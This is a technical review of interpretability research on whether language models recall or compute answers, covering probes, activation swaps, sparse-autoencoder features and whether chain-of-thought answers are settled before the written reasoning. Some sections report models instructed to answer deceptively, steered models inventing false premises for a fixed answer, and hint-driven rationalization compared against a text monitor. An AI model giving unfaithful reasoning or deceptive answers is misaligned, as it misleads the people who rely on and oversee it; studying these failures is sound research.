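A better probe score doesn't establish that a model computed a sub-answer early, just as a failed probe doesn't rule it out. In the repeated study, the probe decoded b before the chain with 64% accuracy. Remainders of both the operands' sum and their difference were also easier to decode, by 0.12 to 0.38, than they would be if the activations held only separate copies of the two operands. The model had therefore mixed the operands, but it hadn't necessarily added them.

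### Swapping the operation

To tell mixing from adding, Merin used an operation swap, the comparison of plus and minus versions already described for the word problems about stickers. A general mixture should make the same combination stand out in both versions, whereas the result of the operation should change with the version. The test statistic is

lead in plus problems = score of the sum − score of the difference

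lead in minus problems = score of the difference − score of the sum

I = average of the two leads

A fixed preference for sums raises one lead and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels out.

The first version of the test used a probe's accuracy as its score. Merin tried it where the answer was known, at the token just before the model writes b in a shortened chain ("b = 5, a = 6"). The model wrote b correctly 91% of the time, so the result had to be forming there. This was an easy case, because a value is often easy to read just before the model writes it. The test still failed, with I = 0.017, below the required 0.05, so it would have missed a value that the model was about to write.

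The comparison failed because probes at that token could decode almost anything that depended on the two operands. Probes for four randomly chosen functions scored between 0.99 and 1.00, as did probes for the sum and the difference. These scores were too close to the maximum for any one function to score clearly higher than the rest.

The second version measures how much of the variation in the activations each value explains, after removing what copies of the inputs account for. The sticker problems for Ouro-1.4B show how it works:

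| Version | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b | Lead of the needed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Minus | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The average of the leads, I, is 0.0045. The needed value explains 0.007 on average, so I is 63% of that, calculated from unrounded values. Merin required at least 30%. In 420 simulated sets of activations that contained copies and mixtures but no computed result, the ratio never exceeded 19%.

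This version passed two new controls, with 65% for a in Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for b in Mistral-7B. But in small transformers trained from scratch, it also gave a positive result at tokens where the value was present but nothing used it, so a positive result is evidence only that a value is present.

### What the re-test could settle

With a chain of thought, the operation swap gave no clear result at either place Merin tested, the end of b's equation and the last token of the question. The difference stood out in both versions, and a small part of the signal changed with the operation. The same pattern appeared in the controls three tokens before the model wrote b, so it doesn't show that an early sub-answer was absent.

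Swapping activations didn't settle the question either. When the chain repeated b's equation, replacing the whole activation at either place, from layer 12 up, changed the written b in none of 40 pairs, as we would expect if the model works from the repeated text. With the shortened chain, replacing the activation at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs, and replacing only the directions for the digit printed there changed it just as often. Replacing the directions for b itself, with the copy of that digit removed, changed it in 2%. The model mainly takes the operand from the printed digit, and we don't know whether it also has b before it starts the chain.

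Direct answers gave Merin a clearer result, through pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. Here is such a pair:

- a = 2 + b, b = 2 + 1, so b is 3 and a is 5
- a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 2, so b is 4 and a is 5

Suppose the model works out b while reading its equation and carries it forward to the answer. Then moving the later activations from the problem with b = 4 into the other problem should give 2 + 4 = 6, which is not the answer to either problem. Merin replaced the whole activation at all five tokens between the equation and the token just before the answer digit, at every layer. This produced the predicted answer in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the operand's own token instead produced that answer in 88–90%. The model therefore doesn't carry the sub-answer forward on its own.

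It might still carry a finished answer, but we can't tell from these pairs because both answers are 5. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, below the 10% Merin had set in advance for a positive result. Most of the effect came from the equals sign right before the answer, which Kudo and colleagues treat as part of the output.

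The direct-answer results therefore fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion that the model has not derived the sub-answer when it finishes reading, apart from a possible weak trace of the answer. Their probe could not have established this, because it predicted b with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the question, where replacing the whole activation had almost no effect on the answer, as with the country in the capital question.

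The results are even weaker evidence about whether the model recalls direct answers. The operands' tokens matter until about layer 23 of 28, so the model forms the answer late. A late calculation would produce this pattern, but Merin notes that a late look-up in a memorized table of three-digit combinations would too.

### The features behind a truth probe

A probe can also find a direction that the model does use and still mislead researchers about what in that direction matters. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements "True" or "False" after being told to answer deceptively. Their probe, a truth direction from earlier research, separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98 (0.5 is chance).

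They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's reading is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues compared two rankings of the features. The first used the absolute value of w·dᵢ, which is the obvious way to find what the probe relies on. The second used how strongly the model's preference for "True" responds to a small change in each feature. The top 16 features of the two rankings had only two in common, so a high rank in the first is weak evidence that the model's sense of truth affects its answer through that feature.

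They then removed features and counted how often the answer flipped. Features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers when they removed 16 and 27% when they removed 54. Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random ones 1%. The probe's own reading showed the opposite pattern, as a comparison of equal-sized sets makes clear:

| Removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
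|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 features shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Top 16 by alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Top 16 by effect of a small change | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The top row explains much of the problem. A feature's contribution depends on its activation as well as its alignment. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reading, while one with 0.3 and 4 adds 1.2. Ranking by alignment alone puts the first feature ahead even though it contributes far less. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by their actual contribution, using the probe and no information about the model's output, they flipped more answers than with the shared features.

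Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's output. But it would have been a mistake to treat the probe's largest weights as a list of the features the model uses.

The 27% and 6% figures probably overstate the contrast. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The study also examines only one layer of one model in detail.

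Removing the features also did not make the model more honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards the word "True", whether or not the statement is true.

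An experimenter could easily make the same mistake with the Lyon question. Suppose they train a probe for France, remove the features with the largest weights, and find that the model still answers "Paris". They may have left the features the model uses to represent France almost untouched, so this result would not show that the model goes straight from Lyon to Paris.

### Where each inference went wrong

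In base-digit extraction, it would have been wrong to assume that the output reads a value from a token just because a probe can. Researchers studying Othello-GPT mistook a complication caused by their own choice of labels for a property of the network. Kudo and colleagues took probe accuracy below a cut-off to mean that a value was absent, but this test would have missed even a digit printed in the question. With the truth probe, it would have been wrong to assume that the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction are the ones that give the direction its effect.

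## Searching for a general marker of recall or reasoning

Most of the methods so far look for a particular value, such as France in the Lyon question, so an experimenter has to know in advance which value the model would need. A more convenient tool would be a general marker, a single signal in the activations that shows whether a model is recalling or reasoning on any prompt. Researchers have found signals that separate factual questions from maths problems almost perfectly. But a model may have memorized the solution to a maths problem, so a signal that detects maths problems doesn't necessarily detect reasoning.

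### One direction for many tasks

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a difference of means, as in the earlier example with French and Japanese cities. Its direction, r, points from the average activation for memory questions to the average activation for reasoning questions, measured at the last token of each question.

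The reasoning questions included GSM8K and a multilingual version of it. The memory questions included PopQA and the humanities part of a Chinese exam. Questions from another exam, MMLU-Pro, were split between the two groups. GPT-4o scored each one from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning), and those above 0.5 counted as reasoning.

In the middle layers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two groups mostly fell on opposite sides along this direction. A question's position along it also tended to rise with GPT-4o's score, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which seem to need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the groups.

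Hong and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of r to the activations in one layer:

h′ = h + αr

They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions. The table shows accuracy before and after steering:

| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
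| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory part | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Some of the gains on MMLU-Pro are large, but most of the rest are small. Hong and colleagues chose the best α on validation questions, so even an unimportant direction might have produced small gains. Random directions tuned the same way would be a useful comparison.

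They also selected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B answered wrongly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's label. Moving the activations to the labelled side corrected 21% of the answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy on these questions could only rise from zero, and guessing among the ten options would get about 10% right.

A comparison within mathematics is more promising. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark varies the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Pushing the activations towards the memory side lowered accuracy on these variants more than on GSM8K, where a small push raised it slightly. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized some of GSM8K. Both benchmarks contain the same kind of word problem, so topic and format can't explain the difference. But a model's answers to familiar problems may be harder to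 disrupt in general, in which case other disturbances of the same size could have a similar effect.

### What the labels measure

The two sets of questions differ in much more than how a model might answer them. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the sets across subjects, languages and question formats, so it can't be detecting only English or multiple choice. But numbers are common in reasoning questions in every language and format, so the direction could still be detecting numbers.

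GPT-4o's scores have the same problem. It was instructed to add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step. The instructions also put "the inference of humanities knowledge" at the recall end of the scale. In one of their examples, a legal question about a building owner's liability scores only 0.35, although the instructions say it requires multi-step reasoning. The correlation of 0.84 therefore partly reflects whether questions contain numbers. By these rules, the Lyon question would count as recall even if the model first derives France and then Paris.

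Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how far the wording alone can separate such questions. The study used 200 maths problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K and 200 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, with similar lengths in both groups. The table compares classifiers by accuracy and by AUROC, the probability that a random maths problem scores higher than a random factual question:

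| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words in the question | 96.0% | 0.99 |
| One direction in the activations of Qwen3-0.6B | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| All 1,024 numbers in an activation | 99.8% | 1.00 |

Before Nabi matched the lengths, length alone separated MATH-500 from PopQA with an AUROC of 0.99. Matching removed most of that shortcut, but the datasets still differ in vocabulary, which separates them nearly as well as the activations do. An AUROC of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that the direction is related to reasoning.

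### Does the direction survive training?

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the direction to train models in *Reasoning or Memorization? Direction-Aware Diversity Exploration in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They calculate it once from the starting model and expect it to remain valid because the training penalizes large departures from that model. During reinforcement learning, their method, DiRL, raises the reward for novel responses on the reasoning side of the direction and lowers it for responses on the memory side. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with DiRL scored 68.5% on MATH-500, compared with 64.6% for standard training and 67.0% for the best rival method.

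Nabi tested this kind of assumption by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with similar reinforcement learning. Across the 28 layers, the direction recalculated after training had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity fell as low as 0.17 in the middle layers, but the recalculated direction separated the questions with an AUROC of 1.00.

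A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose training moves the average maths problem from (4, 1) to (3, 5) and leaves the average factual question at (1, 1). The difference between the two averages changes from (3, 0) to (2, 4), and the cosine similarity of those differences is also 0.45. The groups are now further apart, but the gap along the old direction has shrunk from 3 to 2.

A similarity of 0.45 is still far above the roughly 0.03 typical of unrelated directions with 1,024 numbers. Nabi measured how well the new direction works in the trained model, but did not test the old direction there and did not test DiRL. The old direction may therefore have remained useful, but researchers can't assume that a marker from one version of a model will give comparable readings in the next.

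The labels are a problem here too. The public version had trained on GSM8K, which also supplied some of the maths problems in Nabi's test. If it had memorized any of them, they would still have been labelled as reasoning.

### "Reasoning features" that follow wording

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the same objection on individual features from sparse autoencoders. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the top 100 features that were more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects, but the effect was large for 23–66% of the features in the main experiments.

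Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining features by having Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. For every feature, Gemini found ordinary text that activated it and paraphrased reasoning that did not. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". This is a harsh test, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few failures, and features for simpler concepts might also fail it. The test also does not show whether reasoning is spread over many features.

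They suggest that sparse autoencoders favour such phrases because of how they are trained. In simplified form, training minimizes

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z contains the feature activations, W their directions, and the second term penalizes the total activation. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose reasoning text adds 1 along a direction for the word "wait" and 0.1 along each of 100 directions that depend on the content of the reasoning. The 100 small parts together are as long as the single large one, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. With λ = 0.4, however, the feature for "wait" keeps an activation of 0.8 and the others all disappear.

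This explanation doesn't apply to Hong and colleagues' direction, because a difference of means has no such penalty. But inserting words would also be an easy way to test their direction. If adding "A shop sells 12 pens" before "What is the capital of France?" moved the activation towards the reasoning side, the direction would be responding at least partly to numbers.

### Layers and heads for recall and reasoning

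A marker could also be a part of the model that is active mainly during recall or mainly during reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues looked for such layers, attention heads and neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used only 60 questions, 30 for recall and 30 for reasoning. Some of the reasoning questions were linguistics puzzles. In one, the model is given seven Chickasaw sentences with English translations and has to work out the grammar from them to translate new sentences into Chickasaw.

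They classified 239 attention heads as specialized for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 as mixed, which together make up 74% of the model's heads. They then disabled the specialized parts and measured the change in accuracy:

| Parts disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| The same number of random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is a small double dissociation. With 30 questions of each type, a fall of 15% is only four or five questions. The results for layers are also hard to reconcile. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers mainly support recall and late layers reasoning, yet the layers they consistently classified as reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and their recall layers included 17, 19 and 25. In their abstract they extend the conclusion to Llama 3 and Mistral, but the experiments they describe use only Qwen.

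The synthetic questions add another problem. A typical recall question is "What is the capital of France?" A typical reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The second question is longer, and disabling the "recall parts" may affect the answer less simply because the prompt contains the necessary facts. The model could also ignore those facts and recall that Paris is in Europe. Invented place names would prevent this. The Chickasaw puzzles prevent it too, but they differ from questions about capitals in almost every other way.

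*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports that suppressing the heads associated with knowledge recall badly damaged recall, while suppressing those associated with calculation and inference did less damage to those abilities. If reasoning is spread more widely across a model than recall is, it may be hard to find a small set of heads that marks it.

### The same question, memorized and not

To rule out wording, an experimenter needs the same question under both labels. One way would be to train two copies of a model, each of which memorizes the answers that the other has to compute:

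| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question set X | Memorized | Computed |
| Question set Y | Computed | Memorized |

To be right in all four cells, a signal has to depend on whether the copy being tested memorized the question being asked. A signal that detected only the question's topic or difficulty would give the same reading in both copies, and one that detected only which copy was running would give the same reading for X and Y.

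The experimenter would also have to check that answers are correctly labeled as recalled or computed. Each copy should be able to answer new questions of the same kind, which would suggest that it can compute the answers it didn't memorize. Those answers must be absent from its training data, and Mao and colleagues point out that generating problems from a template doesn't guarantee this when the training corpus is large. Planting false answers, as Du and colleagues did, would show with certainty which answers a copy had memorized, but recall and calculation used overlapping circuits in their networks.

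Yan and colleagues came closer to this design than most by comparing questions within mathematics. Their probe for leaked questions flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions, none of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, and 3 of 100 from another recent benchmark. But the two groups they contrasted contained different questions, and the model had originally got one group wrong and the other right, so the probe could be detecting difficulty as well as memory. They claim their mechanism only for Qwen models because they found no such pattern in Llama.

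*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did compare the same questions before and after a model memorized them. Its detector converts the activations at the start of the answer into digit probabilities at every layer, and a small network classifies those probabilities. The researchers first trained it to separate older benchmark problems that a model could complete word for word from problems released after the model. The AUROC was 0.91–0.98 across four models, but the two groups again contained different questions.

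They then kept the detector fixed and trained a model on a set of target problems, using larger and larger sets of extra weights:

| Extra weights trained | Problems completed word for word | Problems flagged as memorized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 million | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 170 million | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 78.5% | 45.1% |

The questions did not change, so their wording can't explain the increase. The increase is therefore better evidence for a marker of memorization than a comparison between maths and trivia. But the training could have changed how the model answers maths problems in general. A second copy trained equally long on other problems would help rule this out.

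Even after the heaviest training, the detector flagged fewer than half of the problems. It may have missed some recalled answers, or the model may have memorized the text of some problems while still working out their answers. He and colleagues found that the model settled on digits at earlier layers for memorized problems, but it might also settle earlier for easy ones.

### Following the prompt or following memory

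Related research examines whether a model takes its answer from the prompt or from memory when the two conflict. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false claims with different degrees of authority. One prompt states that "The grass is definitely purple", while another presents this as an unverified rumour. They calculated an authority direction as a difference of means, using prompts in which the claim agreed with the model's memory.

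The direction is easy to read and can be used to steer the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the average difference to the rumour prompts made the model follow the false claim 76% of the time instead of 14%. A direction learned from facts about states also identified authority in prompts about countries, with an AUROC of 0.995 to 1.000, and a direction learned from countries worked equally well on states.

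But when Shih and colleagues swapped naturally occurring values along these transferred directions at a single layer, the largest effect was 0.014 for transfer one way and 0.038 for transfer the other way. Changing the authority of the claim itself had shifted the model's choices by 0.454 and 0.492. A signal can therefore transfer almost perfectly between tasks as a probe but have hardly any effect on the answer.

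This doesn't show that the model ignores authority, because later layers could read the wording again after a swap at one layer. In the colour task, Shih and colleagues repeated the swap at eight layers and measured

gap closure = (rise in low-authority prompts + fall in high-authority prompts) / original gap

where the rise and fall are changes in how often the model follows the claim. The result was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. The formula adds two effects, so a complete exchange would score 200%, and 68% is only about a third of that. On questions about what objects are made of, directions learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for directions learned on that task. They did not try repeated swaps with states and countries.

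Hong and colleagues' direction, r, needs the same kind of test. Their steering shows that adding a tuned amount of r can change an answer. Swapping the natural values along r between matched questions would show whether ordinary variation also affects the answer.

A signal that reliably showed whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory would still not show whether the model recalled or computed the answer in the Lyon example. A model that says grass is purple may only be copying a word from the prompt, and a model that answers "Paris" from memory may or may not have identified France as an intermediate step.

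## Answers that can be read before the reasoning is written

Even a reliable marker of recall would not show when a model arrives at its answer. Timing matters once the model writes a chain of thought, because an answer it settled beforehand leaves the written steps with little to do. It is tempting to treat an early answer as a recalled one. But a model can also compute an answer before it writes anything, in the forward pass that finishes the question, and it can recall one halfway through its reasoning. All four combinations are possible:

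| | Settled before the written reasoning | Settled during the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | The capital of France: the model retrieves "Paris", then writes a few sentences about the city before answering | The last word of a famous poem's first verse: the model recites the verse from memory until it gets there |
| Computed | 36 + 59: the model combines a rough sum with a last digit in one pass, then writes out column addition | The sum of eight two-digit numbers: the model adds them in pairs, writes down the four results and adds those |

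The eight-number sum comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early study of whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham and colleagues worked only with text. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question. Then they cut each sample off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer at that point. If the answer no longer changes after the second sentence, the rest of the reasoning was apparently unnecessary.

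They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The altered reasoning had 20% instead of 24%, which gave 6%. The answer options didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

The scores in the table are 0 if the answer never changes, and higher the more often a cut or a mistake changes it:

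| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time in school science. Tasks where reasoning changed the answer more often didn't reliably show larger gains in accuracy. In LogiQA, for example, reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

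Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve the model's results, so extra tokens alone did not help it. On sums, larger models gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often than smaller ones, and all models did so more often on easier sums. We would expect this if a capable model can compute an easy sum in one pass.

An unchanged answer shows that the model could do without the reasoning steps, but it may still have used them. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with or without them, so the two answers would nearly always agree even if the model used the steps whenever it wrote them.

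A changed answer can mislead as well. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted parts of them. Corrupting the last third cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points, which might suggest that the important calculation happens there. But the solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Without that line, the same corruption cost only 4 points. Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately, with these results for Qwen2.5-3B:

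| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The model mostly copied the answer line. It solved only 6% of such problems from the question alone, so it must have used some of the text. A wrong answer line led larger models to a wrong answer less often, and Qwen2.5-32B was still right 94% of the time. However, these models were reading solutions they had not written, and a model may use its own reasoning differently.

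Newer tests measure probabilities instead of counting changed answers. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, define

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

where p is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and q is the probability of the same answer when the prompt forbids reasoning. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.01, necessity is 0.96. If the two are equal, it is 0. The formula needs care near certainty, because p = 0.999 and q = 0.99 give 0.82, although the model hardly needs its reasoning at all. Liu and colleagues compare a model's scores with those of a healthy baseline, which should help. A companion measure swaps in reasoning of the same length from an unrelated task, to test whether the content matters.

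The measures were tested on a model trained to write reasoning for problems whose prompts already stated the answer, and they reportedly can identify rationalization. This training makes rationalization likely but doesn't guarantee it, because a model that has seen the answer could still work through the problem.

### Reading and steering the answer in advance

None of these tests can show whether the answer existed before the reasoning began. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for it in the activations. They studied two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes/no tasks:

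- Does a sentence contain an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Does a statement fit a description of how three objects are ordered?
- Is an action socially acceptable?
- Is a sentence about sport plausible?

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the final colon. For each task, they used 500 questions to build a difference-of-means probe that separates "yes" from "no", then tested it on 500 others. They randomized which answer was option A so that the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

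They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with dots or with a minimally edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range over the five models, except for the accuracy gain, which is an average:

| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by false reasoning |
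|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The probe scored above 0.9 for nearly all models on every task except logical deduction. Cox and colleagues attribute the exception to how useful reasoning is on that task, which suggests that the models work out those answers as they write. That is plausible, but reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions, and the probe could usually predict those answers well.

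Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were both on sports questions, where it changed 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's.

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer by steering along it. On questions a model had answered correctly, they added up to 20 times the difference of means to the model's activations, pushing towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the probe's direction. These flipped up to about half of the answers, the rate expected from guessing between two options. The probe's direction flipped more in every case, and the difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the random vectors flipped fewer answers.

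The steered models often wrote reasons for their new answers. In one example, a model correctly answered that a sentence about Lionel Messi was implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the facts the model wrote were still correct, but its conclusion didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

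Cox and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning is intact when it invents premises to support a fixed answer, because a damaged model would not choose falsehoods that fit the answer so well. Their sample only partly supports this. GPT-5 mini classified 200 responses and found 47 with false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 with true premises and a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 with both faults. Some of these came from strong steering, which tends to make a model incoherent.

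### How committed is a "pre-committed" answer?

Cox and colleagues call the early answer "pre-committed". Removing the reasoning doesn't show that the model committed early, because the model still runs another forward pass before it answers and may work out the answer then. In Merin's direct-answer sums, the answer formed late in much the same way. For Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers, yet the probe scored only 0.69. Either the probe missed an early answer or the model produced its answer at the end.

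False reasoning is a harder test of commitment than no reasoning. A misleading paragraph overturns more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, even though the probe predicts them almost perfectly and they stay the same without any reasoning. Cox and colleagues accept that the models hold their answers "defeasibly", and "first opinion" would describe that better than "commitment". A model probably keeps its first opinion most of the time because it seldom writes such a misleading paragraph for itself.

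The steering has a related weakness. Cox and colleagues took the direction from activations before the reasoning but added it at every token the model wrote, including the final answer. The steering could therefore have pushed the final answer towards "yes" or "no" without changing any answer formed before the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. Such a late push would fit well with the cases where the model's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

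It is also unclear whether the direction represents an answer. When Cox and colleagues converted the directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible". Recognizing that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima is most of what that question requires, but it could be a step towards the answer rather than the answer itself. A classifier that saw only the words of the question would be a useful comparison, since it might predict many of the answers too.

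*Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that decides whether to intervene, and shows that switching reasoning on or off can greatly change how well a probe on the prompt predicts the decision. With reasoning off, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. With reasoning on, a probe at the same position did little better than the text, and only a probe applied after the reasoning reached 0.976.

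Cox and colleagues got broadly similar results when they tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was clearly weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than steering in random directions, even on anachronisms. They suggest that training for long reasoning makes the answer depend more on the written text. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, likewise found that the final answer could be decoded only at chance level before the reasoning, on a synthetic task that Qwen3.5-4B went on to solve 98.7% of the time.

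But some reasoning models do show early decisions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. Steering at the strongest setting flipped 11% to 79% of decisions when the models reasoned, while steering with a direction from an unrelated true/false task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for a song when the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered it set the volume to 100.

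These results have some of the same gaps. The prompt lists the available tools, and sometimes there are none, in which case any probe could predict the decision from the prompt alone. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered throughout generation. On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call worked in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, it should not have made steering easier, so the steering probably worked partly by changing what the model wrote.

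Refusals may also be decided early. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), probes at the first token of the reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether a model would refuse a request. The paper's text comparison used only the first word of the reasoning, so it can't rule out that the probes relied on the wording of the request.

### Answers that follow a hint

An experimenter can also try to plant an early answer by putting a hint in the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions with and without one. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked one option as correct. Comparing the two answers gives each response a label:

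| Answer without the hint | Option hinted at | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| B | B | B | Aligned |

Someone who sees only the hinted run can't easily tell the first case from the third, because in both the model chooses B and gives reasons for it. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed responses that mentioned an expert's opinion or a formatting hint, then trained nonlinear probes to tell motivated cases from aligned ones. They compared the probes with a text monitor, GPT-5 nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

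A probe on activations from before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better, though only slightly in Llama. Before the reasoning, it is harder to separate motivated cases from all the others, because the others still include the resistant cases. The average AUROC for that task ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

GPT-5 nano is a small model, so a stronger monitor might close the gap. More importantly, a probe can succeed at this task without finding a settled answer. To separate motivated from aligned cases, it needs information about which option the hint favours and which the model would otherwise choose. A nonlinear probe can compare the two itself, much as such a probe could work out disc colours in Othello-GPT. It might also detect that the model is unsure, since a hint is more likely to change an unsure model's answer.

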